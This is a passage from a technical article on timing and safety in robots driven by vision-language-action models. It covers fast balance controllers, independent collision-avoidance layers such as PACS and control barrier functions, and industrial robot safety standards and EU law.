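Faster computers are narrowing the speed gap between VLAs and balance control. NVIDIA's *GR00T WholeBodyControl* lists a May 2026 workflow that combines this controller with a newer VLA, GR00T N1.7. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* reports that a call to the model takes about 126 ms on the Jetson AGX Thor, an onboard robot computer, or 40 ms when optimised.

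If the calls run back to back, the average delay is one and a half times the length of a call, or 189 ms for the ordinary version and 60 ms for the optimised one. The ordinary version's delay is about twice what the pendulum rule allows. The optimised version is fast enough by this calculation, but the remaining 30 ms would have to cover delays from the camera, the motors and any slow calls. The call times are also medians of only 20 calls, measured with one camera and a version of the model trained for a simulated arm.

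Figure divides the work similarly. Its page on the first version of *Helix* explains that vision-language models are general but slow, while the networks that usually drive robots are fast but not general. In Helix 02, System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction, and System 1 produces joint targets from cameras, joint sensors and fingertips that can detect a force of three grams. Below them, System 0 is a whole-body controller that handles balance and contact using only joint and body motion.

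Figure doesn't state how often System 2 runs or how many images a second System 1 receives, so the 200 joint targets a second may come from fewer than 200 images. The company's main demonstration is a four-minute run in which the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts.

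A later version, Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes where it had no training. In *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports a success rate of 56%, compared with 8% without pretraining on data of human behaviour. Fast balance control keeps such a robot upright, but evidently doesn't ensure that it does the right thing in an unfamiliar room.

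### Drones

A quadcopter moves sideways by tilting, so a small error in tilt soon becomes a large error in position. If the tilt stays 5 degrees off, the drone drifts 11 cm in half a second and 43 cm in a second. If the motors stop, it falls 1.2 m in half a second.

Drones normally have a fast controller that uses motion sensors to correct their tilt hundreds of times a second. Many also have a position controller that makes the drone hover when no commands arrive. A slow trajectory generator can work on top of these controllers, because it only has to choose where to fly next.

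The controllers don't help with obstacles they can't detect. At 10 m/s, a drone flies 5 m during half a second without a new image, and braking at 5 m/s² takes another 10 m. This may be acceptable high above a field, but not between trees or near people. Hovering is also only a temporary way to stop, since it drains the battery and requires the drone to know its position.

### Road vehicles and the other meaning of "open-loop"

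A car is easier to stabilise than a drone but harder to stop safely. If a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) keeps its steering straight as the road begins to curve with a radius of 500 m, it is 22 cm off course after half a second and 90 cm after one second. A simple steering controller can prevent this drift by following the planned path, even if the planner updates the path only a few times a second.

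Traffic changes too quickly for a car to drive for long without new observations. Two cars approaching each other at 30 m/s each close a 30 m gap in half a second. An automatic stop, which can protect people near a robot arm, may endanger people on a road. Stopping from 30 m/s at 6 m/s² takes five seconds and 75 m, and a car that stops in a motorway lane can be hit from behind.

In driving research, "open-loop" often refers to a kind of test rather than a way of driving. The test replays a recorded drive, so the planner never controls the car. At each moment, the planner receives the recorded observations and proposes a path for the next few seconds. Its score depends on how close this path is to the one the human driver took. The demonstration error $J_{\text{demo}}$ measures the same thing for a robot that imitates a person.

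Suppose a planner drifts 10 cm to the right every second. In the replay, the car returns to the human driver's path at every new frame, so the planner is never more than 10 cm off in the first second of its plan. If the planner controlled the car and nothing corrected the drift, a car 80 cm from the right lane marking would cross it after eight seconds. Replay can also be too harsh, because a planner that waits behind a cyclist scores poorly if the human driver overtook.

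In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, and in a reactive simulation the other cars respond to it. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners in open-loop replay and in reactive simulation on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. One of the paper's planners received the centre line of the lane and the car's own recent motion, but no information about other vehicles. It scored 86 out of 100 in replay but 54 in the reactive simulation. A rule-based planner that simulated several speeds and lane positions and chose the best scored 42 in replay and 92 in the reactive simulation.

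A planner that ignores all other traffic can therefore do very well in replay, probably because people mostly continue as they were already driving. The simulation is also an imperfect test, because its other cars follow a simple rule and the rule-based planner chose between its options using criteria close to the benchmark's. The planner's score of 92 may therefore overstate how well it drives.

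Developers of robot arms use replay tests too. In ChunkVLA-AM, the predicted gripper positions differed from the recorded ones by 1.74 mm on average over the three axes. The largest error was in height, at 3.87 mm, and height errors also caused all three failures on the real arm. In this case the replay test identified the weakness, but nobody could have predicted from the 3.87 mm error that one block in 14 would fall over.

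Such results can easily look reassuring. For the optimised GR00T N1.7, Jetson AI Lab replayed five recorded trajectories and describes the error as essentially unchanged, although the mean absolute error was 21% higher than for the original model. The lab also reports equal task success in closed-loop tests, which is much better evidence that the faster version still works.

### Endoscopes, and how a quoted control rate can mislead

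Doctors use an endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera at its tip, to look inside the stomach and other organs. *EndoVLA-OOV* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts π0.5 to bend the tip until a described spot, such as a raised nodule, comes into view. The model controls only the two bending motors. A person inserts the endoscope and sets its starting position.

They distinguish two rates that people easily confuse. If a call takes $T$ seconds and returns $H$ actions, then

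$$A = \frac{1}{T}, \qquad B = \frac{H}{T}$$

where $A$ is the number of new observations the model can process per second, and $B$ is the number of actions it can generate per second. Their model takes 70.1 ms per call and returns 20 actions, so $A$ is 14.3 and $B$ is 285.

The motors receive 20 commands per second, which differs from both numbers. Each new chunk replaces what is left of the old one, so the endoscope uses only one or two of the 20 actions before the next chunk arrives. If a developer doubled the chunk length without making the call take longer, $B$ would double, but the endoscope would respond no faster.

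If something moves just after the model takes an image, the endoscope can take up to 190 ms to respond, plus any delay in the camera and motors, although its control rate of 285 Hz suggests a response within 4 ms. The two calls take up to 140 ms, and the wait for the next command slot adds up to 50 ms. The average delay is about 130 ms. For a patient who breathes 15 times a minute, this is a phase lag of only 12 degrees, so the tip could follow the movement well. For a heartbeat of 70 beats per minute, the lag is about 55 degrees, and the corrections would come noticeably late.

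Ng and colleagues tested the endoscope in artificial stomachs and in organs outside the body, where there is no movement from breathing or a heartbeat. In the main test on a second, thinner endoscope, it found the target in 28 of 30 trials but kept it near the centre of the image for two seconds in only 20 of those 28. Ng and colleagues suggest that the VLA should search for the target and then hand over to a faster controller that steers directly by the target's position in the image, but they have not tested this.

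The endoscope also shows that the answer to the first of the four questions can depend on a machine's software. The endoscope's commands are motor speeds, not positions. If the current chunk runs out before the next one arrives, the motors keep their last speed, so the tip continues to bend until new commands arrive or it reaches a limit. A simple timeout that sets the speed to zero would make the tip hold its position.

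Stopping is usually safe for a camera in the stomach. It is less safe for a surgical robot with a needle in the patient, because breathing moves the tissue while the needle stays where it is.

### What a fast controller can fix

In all the tested systems, something faster or simpler takes over between plans:

| System | New plans per second | Commands per second | Fast control underneath | Between plans |
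|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChunkVLA-AM, arm | At most 2.6 | About 25 | The arm's own controller | Executes eight actions, then waits |
| SONIC with its planner, humanoid | Up to 10 | 50, repeated at 500 | Controllers in each joint | A 50 Hz network balances the robot |
| Helix 02, humanoid | Not published | 200 | 1,000 Hz network | System 0 balances the robot |
| EndoVLA-OOV, endoscope | 14.3 | 20 | Bending motors | Continues the old chunk, then holds the last speed |

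The arm with the slowest replanning worked well because its controller kept it stable and nothing else in the scene moved. The humanoids need quicker corrections, but the balance network makes them, so a humanoid can also use a slow generator to decide what to do.

Contact is harder to delegate to a faster controller. When an object slips, human touch reflexes correct the grip within about 75 ms, according to Zhang and Deng. A single call to π0 takes about as long, so a robot that relies on the model alone would often drop the object before receiving a new action chunk.

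A slightly wrong plan can also produce a large force. Suppose a chunk commands the gripper to a point 20 mm below the surface of a table. If the arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, it presses down with 10 newtons. At 10,000 newtons per metre, it would press with 200 newtons unless a limit stopped it first.

Engineers can add this softness by building real springs into the arm, programming the motors to produce the force that a spring would, or measuring the force at the wrist and shifting the position target so that the arm gives way. The last method also works on stiff industrial arms, whose gearboxes make it difficult to estimate outside forces from the motor current. Zhang and Deng note that few learned policies set the stiffness. Designers therefore usually have to pick a value that is high enough for the task and low enough for an accidental collision.

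None of these controllers detects a child who runs in front of the robot. If the scene can change faster than the model replans, the robot also needs a safety layer that senses the surroundings independently.

The safety layer needs a safe action to take, which for many arms can be a stop. A humanoid has to keep its balance controller running while it moves into a stable stance, a drone needs somewhere to land, and a car may have to continue to the side of the road. For these machines, a safety case has to show that the sensors, power and controllers needed for the manoeuvre still work when the trajectory generator has failed.

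## What tests of independent safety layers show

A safety layer can run a hundred times while a VLA computes one chunk, because it only checks whether the robot could hit someone before it can stop, while the VLA has to compute from camera images how to fold a towel. The check uses the joint positions, the positions of nearby people and the robot's planned motion. It is mostly geometry, and an ordinary processor can finish it in under a millisecond.

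Chunks make it easier for the safety layer to plan and check a stop. A moving arm can't stop instantly, so the layer needs the path the arm will follow while it brakes. With the joint limits in the main experiment below, a joint turning at 2 radians per second takes 0.225 seconds to stop and turns another 13 degrees in that time. If a policy outputs only the next target, the layer has no path beyond it. A chunk contains that path, so the layer can plan a stop along it and check the whole stop in advance.

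### Path-consistent safety filtering

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a layer of this kind called PACS (path-consistent safety filtering), which can slow or stop the arm but never steers it off its planned path. PACS builds on SARA shield, which *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes.

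When a chunk arrives, the software adds the predicted joint movements to the current joint angles to get a list of waypoints. It then computes the fastest trajectory through them that stays within each joint's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes). This takes about 5 ms and gives the arm an exact position and speed for every moment.

The layer then repeats a check up to 1,000 times a second. It takes the next short piece of the trajectory and adds a stopping motion that brakes the arm along the planned path. For this combined motion, it computes every place the arm could occupy and every place a person could reach in the same time. These regions come from reachable sets, the sets of all states that a system could get into. The layer represents arm segments and body parts as capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) and enlarges them to allow for uncertainty.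 In the simplest version, the radius of the capsule around a hand grows as

$$r(t) = r_0 + e + v_{\max}(t + d)$$

where $r_0$ is the radius of the hand, $e$ the largest measurement error, $d$ the sensor delay and $v_{\max}$ the highest speed a hand can have, here 1.6 m/s. With a radius of 5 cm, an error of 2 cm and a delay of 20 ms, the capsule reaches a radius of 46 cm by the end of a 0.225-second stop.

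If the two regions don't overlap, the arm carries out the next piece and the layer stores the new stopping motion. If they overlap, the arm carries out the stopping motion from the last successful check. Once the person moves away, the arm speeds up again along the same path.

Some tasks, such as taking a block from someone's hand, require contact. For these, the layer permits an overlap if the arm's kinetic energy is below a limit for the body part. Römer and colleagues set the limit at 0.265 joules for a hand that can move freely, 0.014 joules for a hand that the arm could trap, and 0.001 joules for an eye. For an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 36, 8 and 2 cm per second.

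### The guarantee and its assumptions

The guarantee that the arm always has a safe way to stop follows by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose it later has a stopping motion that passed the check. If the next check succeeds, the arm gets a new stopping motion. If the check fails, the arm uses the old one, which is still valid because the earlier check covered everything the person could do until the arm came to rest.

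This argument does not depend on the model, so developers can keep the safety case's evidence for the layer after retraining the model, but not after fitting a longer gripper or allowing heavier loads.

The argument does depend on several assumptions about the arm and the people around it, most of which Thumm and colleagues state explicitly:

| Assumption | Example of how it could fail |
|---|---|
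| The sensors locate every person, with a known maximum error and delay | Someone reaches in from behind a shelf |
| No body part approaches the arm faster than 1.6 m/s | Someone stumbles |
| The arm follows its trajectory with a known maximum error | The load is heavier than expected |
| Where contact is allowed, people don't push themselves into the arm | Someone turns their head into a fork |
| The layer knows every surface against which the arm could trap someone | Someone moves a table |

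The assumed speed is already out of date for hands, for which the 2024 edition of the standard uses 2.0 m/s. At that speed, the radius in the example would be 10 cm larger. Engineers can easily change this number, but braking would then be more frequent.

The sensing assumption is harder to satisfy. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system in their laboratory and suggest laser scanners or depth cameras as alternatives. A care home would need a system that detects every resident, including anyone under a blanket, and has a proven limit on its error.

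### Trials on a real arm

Römer and colleagues tested PACS on a Franka FR3 arm. In the sorting task, the arm put red blocks into a box while a person took the green ones, and no contact was allowed. In the handover task, it took blocks from a moving hand. In the measured runs of the feeding task, it put a fork with food into the cut-out mouth of a printed face. A separate feeding demonstration used a real person.

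Each setting had 30 runs with the safety layer and 30 without it. The handover tests covered both a diffusion policy and SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model.

| Setting | Success without the layer | Success with the layer | Time steps in violation without the layer | Time steps in violation with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% | 0% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% | 0% |
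| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% | 0% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% | 0% |
| Average | 79% | 80% | 56% | 0% |

The layer hardly affected success. In each setting, the number of successful runs changed by at most one.

The paper counts a time step as a violation if the arm has more energy than the limit allows while it could be touching the person, given the uncertainties. The 56% therefore doesn't mean that the arm was hitting people more than half the time. The safety layer enforces the same condition that the researchers used to count violations, so the zeros show that the software worked as designed in these runs, but they don't independently measure harm.

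Braking probably has so little effect on success because the policy's input doesn't include speed. Römer and colleagues gave it current images and joint angles, which are the same for a slow arm as for a fast one in the same position. A policy with a second or two of past frames, which Zeng and colleagues found useful for frequent replanning, could detect the slowdown and might respond badly. The real-arm trials didn't include such a policy.

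A check took 0.20 ms on average, a fifth of the time available at 1,000 checks per second. Because this is an average, some checks could still run late, but this need not be dangerous. If the software treats a late check as a failed one, the arm starts its stored stop.

The layer can still slow the arm's work. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks, near an arm, and then simulated how much of its motion the arm would have completed with different safety methods. An arm that stopped whenever someone came within 1.17 m of its base completed only 6.8% of the motion it would have completed without any safety method. An arm that used reachable sets and allowed no contact completed 59.2%. SARA shield, which permits gentle contact and checks whether the arm could trap someone, raised this to 92.6%.

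### Braking or steering away

Many other safety layers use a control barrier function, which lets them steer the robot around a person as well as slow it down. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state that is positive when the state is safe, such as the distance to a person minus a margin. The layer then requires that

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

so the closer the robot gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. At each step, the layer solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the policy's own.

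Suppose that $\alpha$ is 10 per second and the gripper has 1 cm of clearance left, so the clearance may shrink by at most 10 cm per second. The policy commands 30 cm/s towards a stationary hand and 10 cm/s to the left. The closest permitted command cuts the forward speed to 10 cm/s and keeps the sideways speed, so the gripper moves at 45 degrees to the forward direction instead of 18. PACS would reduce both speeds by the same factor and keep the gripper on its path. If the hand also approached at 30 cm/s, the barrier function would make the gripper back away at 20 cm/s, whereas PACS would only stop it.

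On the sorting task, the arm succeeded in 43% of runs with a barrier function and 80% with PACS, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. When the barrier function made the arm back away to positions far from its usual path, the policy had no relevant demonstrations to follow and often couldn't recover. This is compounding error in which the safety layer causes the first deviation.

The difference was even larger in simulation, where a ball moved across the table during three tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. Each result comes from 100 runs.

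| Success rate | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard controller, no safety layer | 100% | 99% | 74% |
| PACS trajectories with the checks switched off | 92% | 83% | 34% |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% |
| Control barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% |

On the Square task, in which the arm fits a square nut over a peg, success fell from 74% to between 30% and 38% with PACS. Success was just as low with the checks switched off, so braking can't be the main cause, and a layer can reduce success even when it never intervenes. Römer and colleagues blame small errors from converting the policy's gripper positions into joint angles, a conversion the standard controller doesn't need. The execution horizon may also have contributed. The standard controller executed eight actions per chunk, but the paper lists two for the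 simulated policy with PACS, and Lazzati and colleagues found that shorter horizons reduce success on this task.

A layer that only brakes will also stop an arm in front of a box on its planned path, and the arm will stay there unless the policy plans another route. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, placed an obstacle on the direct path in every run and used a barrier function to steer a real arm around it. In 20 runs per setting, the barrier function prevented every collision, but with ordinary demonstrations π0.5 completed only 5% of runs and GR00T N1.5 only 40%.

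They then replaced 150 of the 200 demonstrations for each task with more varied ones. In one version, the demonstrator took curved or sideways routes with no obstacle present. In the other, the demonstrator passed to the left or right of obstacles, or over them. Success rose to between 65% and 90%, which suggests that barrier functions did badly in the earlier tests mostly because the policies lacked suitable training data. Zhang and colleagues' method of adding noise to demonstrations works on the same principle.

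The filter was still necessary despite the varied demonstrations. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions in 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and in 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

Barrier functions give weaker protection when the obstacle moves and the layer has to track it with a camera. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested this with objects the arm was supposed to avoid. In simulation, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 66% to 27%. A small real arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

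The moving objects in the simulation travelled at only 5 cm/s, whereas a hand can move at 1.6 m/s or more. The filter updated the object's position every fifth control step, or about four times a second, so a hand can travel 40 cm between updates. Agarwal and Raghunathan acknowledge that the mathematical guarantee doesn't hold under these conditions and treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result. When the optimisation had no solution, the software executed the policy's original command, but stopping would be much better near people.

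### RAIL, an earlier and slower check

*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) combined a learned policy with a checked stop before PACS did. It checks the part of each chunk that the robot is about to execute, and searches for a backup plan that could bring the robot to a stop afterwards. If either step fails, the robot follows its previous backup plan. For a robot arm, the software computes a region that is certain to contain everything the arm could sweep through between waypoints.

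On a real arm that moved objects among wine glasses, this took 0.42 seconds per plan. The arm could keep moving because the software checked the next plan while the arm carried out the current one. Checking ahead only works if the obstacles don't move, which Jung and colleagues assume. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 67 cm in 0.42 seconds.

RAIL also tested policies that keep proposing motions that fail the check. In a simulated task, the robot had to pick a can out of clutter. The diffusion policy had learned to push the other objects aside, so it succeeded in 78% of runs but only 58% were free of violations. With RAIL, 68% of runs succeeded, all safely, but they took nearly twice as long. With ACT as the policy, safe success fell slightly, from 62% to 58%.

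### Constraints inside generation

Designers can also build the safety constraints into the generator so that it produces safe plans. SafeDiffuser, first released in 2023, applies a barrier function to the plan at every refining step. Generating a plan with $H$ waypoints in $K$ steps therefore requires solving about $H \times K$ small optimisation problems.

Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, point out a gap in SafeDiffuser's guarantee: it applies from one refining step to the next, not from one moment of the robot's motion to the next. The finished waypoints may all be safe, but the robot might not be able to follow them. For example, a plan could jump from one side of an obstacle to the other between two waypoints.

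Jang, Ancha and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*, measured how much this matters. One of their tests used a simulated one-legged hopping robot that had to keep its body below a height limit:

| Method | Did the plans respect the limit? | Violation rate during execution | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffuser | Yes | 85% | 1,012 ms |
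| SafeFlowMatcher | Yes | 99% | 830 ms |
| SafeStreamingFlow | Yes | 0% | 7 ms |

SafeFlowMatcher (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) enforces the constraint only on the final path, not on the half-finished ones. This didn't help the hopping robot, because it drifted away from its plan. Jang and colleagues' SafeStreamingFlow generates one step at a time and corrects each command just before the robot executes it, so it works much like a separate filter. It had no violations in this test, but its violation rate was still 20% on one simulated racing track. Jang and colleagues haven't proved that a permitted command always exists, and they tested only in simulation.

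PC-Diffuser applies the path-consistent idea during plan generation for driving. At each refining step, it simulates how a car would follow the current plan and corrects the car's speed but not its steering. Ku and Lyu tested it on 68 simulated traffic scenes in which the original planner always crashed. The collision rate fell to 10%, compared with 79% to 89% for three versions of SafeDiffuser. Correcting only the finished plan gave 17%, so correcting it throughout generation probably helped. But PC-Diffuser was five times slower than the original planner, producing two plans per second.

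Their proof also treats a stationary car as safe because its own movement can't reduce the distance to other cars, although other cars can still hit it. Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to simulated cars that sometimes swarm unnaturally around the planner's car.

Other methods from 2026 correct whole chunks for robot arms. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) applies a barrier function to the finished chunk. In one test, this led the arm around a bottle. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) makes the correction during generation, so the model can adapt the rest of the chunk to it. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) adds model predictive control to every refining step and tests the combination on a physical Franka arm as well as in simulation.

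These methods can produce detours that a braking layer can't, and better plans should mean the layer intervenes less often. But the methods can only use the information the robot had when it generated the plan, so the example arm would still need a separate layer with its own, more frequent measurements.

### How much 30 runs can prove

PACS had no violations in 30 runs per setting. If the true chance of a violation is $p$ per run, the chance of 30 clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^{30}$. Setting this to 5% gives

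$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

At 95% confidence, the trials are therefore consistent with a violation in almost one run in ten. Pooling all 120 runs lowers the upper limit to 2.5%, but this assumes that the four settings are equally risky, and a quarter of the runs used a printed face.

Trials alone would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that fewer than one run in 10,000 has a violation. At 33 seconds each, roughly the average for the sorting task, those runs would take 11 days of continuous operation with someone constantly reaching into the workspace. The case for PACS therefore has to rest on the proof, which holds only if its assumptions are true.

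Engineers can test some of these assumptions much faster than they can test the whole system. An hour of operation at 1,000 readings a second gives 3.6 million measurements of the tracking error, with no person present. Successive readings are very similar, so the tests need to cover different loads, speeds and arm positions. The measurements should also continue after installation, because joints wear.

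Thumm and colleagues tested the contact part of SARA shield by driving the arm into a force sensor. They ran five collisions for each of 20 combinations of body part and tool shape, and the impact force never exceeded the limit. But they entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so these tests don't show that sensors would have located a real person.

The assumption that the safety layer can reliably detect people is the hardest to test, because the failures that matter are rare and depend on the site. A system might track a thousand people correctly and then miss someone crouching under the table. The layer also needs its own sensors, because if it used the model's cameras, it could fail at the same time as the model, as learned failure detectors can.

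### Hazards that braking does not remove

An arm that stops exactly as planned can still hurt a person. If it has trapped someone's hand against a table, a stiff position controller may keep pressing after the arm has stopped. SARA shield limits the energy of the initial impact but needs a separate mechanism to reduce the clamping force afterwards. In Thumm and colleagues' tests, a force sensor on the arm triggered that mechanism within 100 ms.

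Stopping can also leave the robot in an unsafe position. In the feeding task, the arm might stop with the fork in someone's mouth just as they cough and jerk their head forward, and the layer would still classify the stationary fork as safe.

The gripper and the objects it holds create further risks. A knife may extend beyond the capsule that represents the gripper, so the layer needs the knife's size and shape. If the arm drops a glass, braking won't stop the glass from falling. The gripper can also injure a finger by closing on it while the rest of the arm is still.

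Some harmful actions involve no dangerous arm movement. A robot could pour boiling water into a cup that someone is holding while moving slowly and keeping its arm well clear of their hand. A layer that checks only positions and energy would allow this. The safety case needs other protection against such actions, such as a limit on the water temperature.

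## What standards, law and incident records mean for a safety case

Engineers choose a safety layer's assumptions, but an assessor will usually compare them with published standards. The main standard for a factory arm is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), so the work began well before robots ran on VLAs. None of the standard's clause headings mentions machine learning, but its requirements apply whatever software produces the motion.

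### What ISO 10218 requires

Part 1 covers the robot by itself, which ISO (2025) classes as partly completed machinery. Part 2 covers the application, meaning the robot and its gripper, workpieces, task program and surrounding equipment. The two parts now include most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a space with people.

The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative (ISO, 2025, Part 2). A light arm with rounded edges, for instance, is still dangerous if it holds a knife. This definition is hard to apply to a VLA, because the task program is part of the application and a model that accepts any written instruction has no fixed program. Whoever writes the risk assessment must either restrict the instructions or consider the worst thing the arm could do with the objects in its reach.

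Part 2 describes two main ways to protect people who share a space with a moving arm. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps far enough away from people to stop before it touches them. In power and force limiting, contact may happen, but the robot can't press or strike hard enough to injure anyone. Anyone who claims to meet Part 2 has to follow its annex on separation distance, while its annex on contact limits is only guidance.

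ISO/TS 15066 allowed a force of up to 140 newtons on a trapped hand, and twice that in a brief impact if the hand can move away. The stiff arm that pressed on a table with 200 newtons would exceed the limit for a trapped hand, but the soft arm, at 10 newtons, would not.

Power and force limiting suits chunked policies well because it doesn't depend on how quickly the model responds. If the arm can't hurt anyone, it matters much less that the policy goes half a second without new images. The drawback is that the arm has to move slowly. The energy limits that Römer and colleagues used kept a 4 kg arm to 36 cm per second or less.

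Either method fails if a sensor, processor or brake fails at the wrong moment. The standard therefore treats each protective task, such as monitoring the speed or triggering a protective stop, as a safety function with a required reliability. Engineers usually express this reliability as a performance level from a to e, defined in a separate standard, ISO 13849-1. At level d, a safety function fails dangerously less than once per million hours on average, and at level e less than once per ten million. A failure counts as dangerous if it would stop the function from working when needed, even if nobody gets hurt.

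The 2011 edition generally required level d. The 2025 edition sets the requirements for individual safety functions in a binding annex. Part 1 also divides robots into Class I and Class II, with different functional safety requirements, and includes a test for the maximum force of a Class I robot.

Designers normally reach these levels with duplicate components, self-checks and known failure rates for relays and processors. These methods let them calculate the reliability of a stop circuit, but not of a neural network. A network can misclassify a grey sleeve as a towel without any component failing, and it may well make the same mistake every time.

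ISO 10218 also assumes a workplace with trained adults and no public access. Part 2 excludes household products, healthcare, service robots that the public can approach, and the hazards of moving bases (ISO, 2025). The standard could therefore apply to the example arm in a factory but not in a care home. Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, and a revised version was in its final approval phase in June 2026, according to ISO.

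### The protective separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring depends on one formula, and reaction time appears in it twice. For constant speeds, the version in ISO/TS 15066 reduces to

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $S$ is the smallest permitted distance between a person and the nearest moving part of the robot. The other terms are:

- $v_h$ is the speed at which the person approaches, and $v_r$ the speed at which the robot approaches the person.
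- $T_r$ is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the robot starts to brake.
- $T_s$ is the stopping time, from the start of braking to standstill, and $B$ is the distance the robot covers in that time.
- $C$ is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

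Suppose a person and the arm move toward each other, the person at 1.6 m/s and the arm at 1 m/s. The arm needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop, and the last three terms add up to 0.2 m. In the timing calculations, the example arm with synchronous execution had a worst-case reaction time of 0.682 seconds. An independent sensor with its own processor might react in 0.1 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Model reacts, 0.682 s | Independent sensor, 0.1 s |
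|---|---|---|
| Person's travel before braking starts | 1.09 m | 0.16 m |
| Person's travel during braking | 0.48 m | 0.48 m |
| Robot's travel before braking starts | 0.68 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion and position errors | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 2.60 m | 1.09 m |

Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the clearance the arm needs. If the arm can reach 0.8 m in every direction, it needs an empty circle of about 36 square metres when it relies on the model to react, and 11 square metres when it relies on the independent sensor.

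Slowing the arm down doesn't make up for a slow reaction. Even if the arm moved so slowly that its travel and stopping time were close to zero, the person would still cover 1.09 m during the 0.682-second reaction time. With the margins, the required separation would be 1.29 m, which is more than the separation required at full speed with the independent sensor.

The 2.6 m figure is also optimistic because it uses typical delays and assumes that the model brakes at the first opportunity. The shortest asynchronous cycle, 0.235 seconds, would reduce the distance to about 1.4 m, which seems competitive but doesn't account for how reliably the model brakes.

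An arm cannot hand someone a cup from either distance. To allow that, the designers would have to use separation monitoring while the person is far away and switch to low speed and limited force when the person comes close.

### Humanoids don't have a finished standard

A robot arm with a fixed base is usually in a safe state once it stops, and the standards for industrial robots rely on this. The engineering association IEEE (2025) points out in a report on humanoids that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable without active control.

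ISO 25785-1 is meant to close this gap for industrial robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. According to the original proposal for it, published by ISO, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites.

In June 2026, ISO listed the standard as a committee draft at stage 30.20, where the committee's members comment on the text. It would normally need a wider vote before publication. The draft covers only the robot and excludes homes, public spaces and robots whose speed and direction an operator controls directly. A second part will cover applications. A European version is in preparation. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026) links the Serbian adoption project, approved in January, to the EU's new machinery law.

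Anyone writing a safety case for a factory humanoid today therefore has to argue from a general risk assessment and use as guidance a draft that may still change.

China has moved faster. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that its market regulator approved six humanoid standards, including one on how robots perceive their surroundings. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), in the newspaper Beijing Daily (北京日报), gives some of the requirements, which take effect on 1 April 2027. A humanoid must update its body state at least 200 times a second and recompute its whole-body motion at least every 20 ms. The standards also recommend a joint control cycle of at most 1 ms and a speed of at most 0.5 m/s near people.

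The three timing figures concern the robot's control of its own body. A humanoid could meet them and still act on a camera image that is most of a second old. At 0.5 m/s, it would walk 34 cm in the 0.682 seconds that the example arm may need to respond. The speed limit is more useful for protecting people because it applies no matter how slow the model is.

### EU law and self-learning safety functions

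The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms that a package of AI amendments in July 2026 left this date unchanged. The Regulation covers most robots sold in the EU but excludes aircraft, ordinary road vehicles and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories.

How the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) treats a trajectory generator depends on whether the model performs a safety function. The regulation defines this as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Under the regulation, software can be a safety component in its own right.

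Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories that an outside body must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another is machines with such a system built in.

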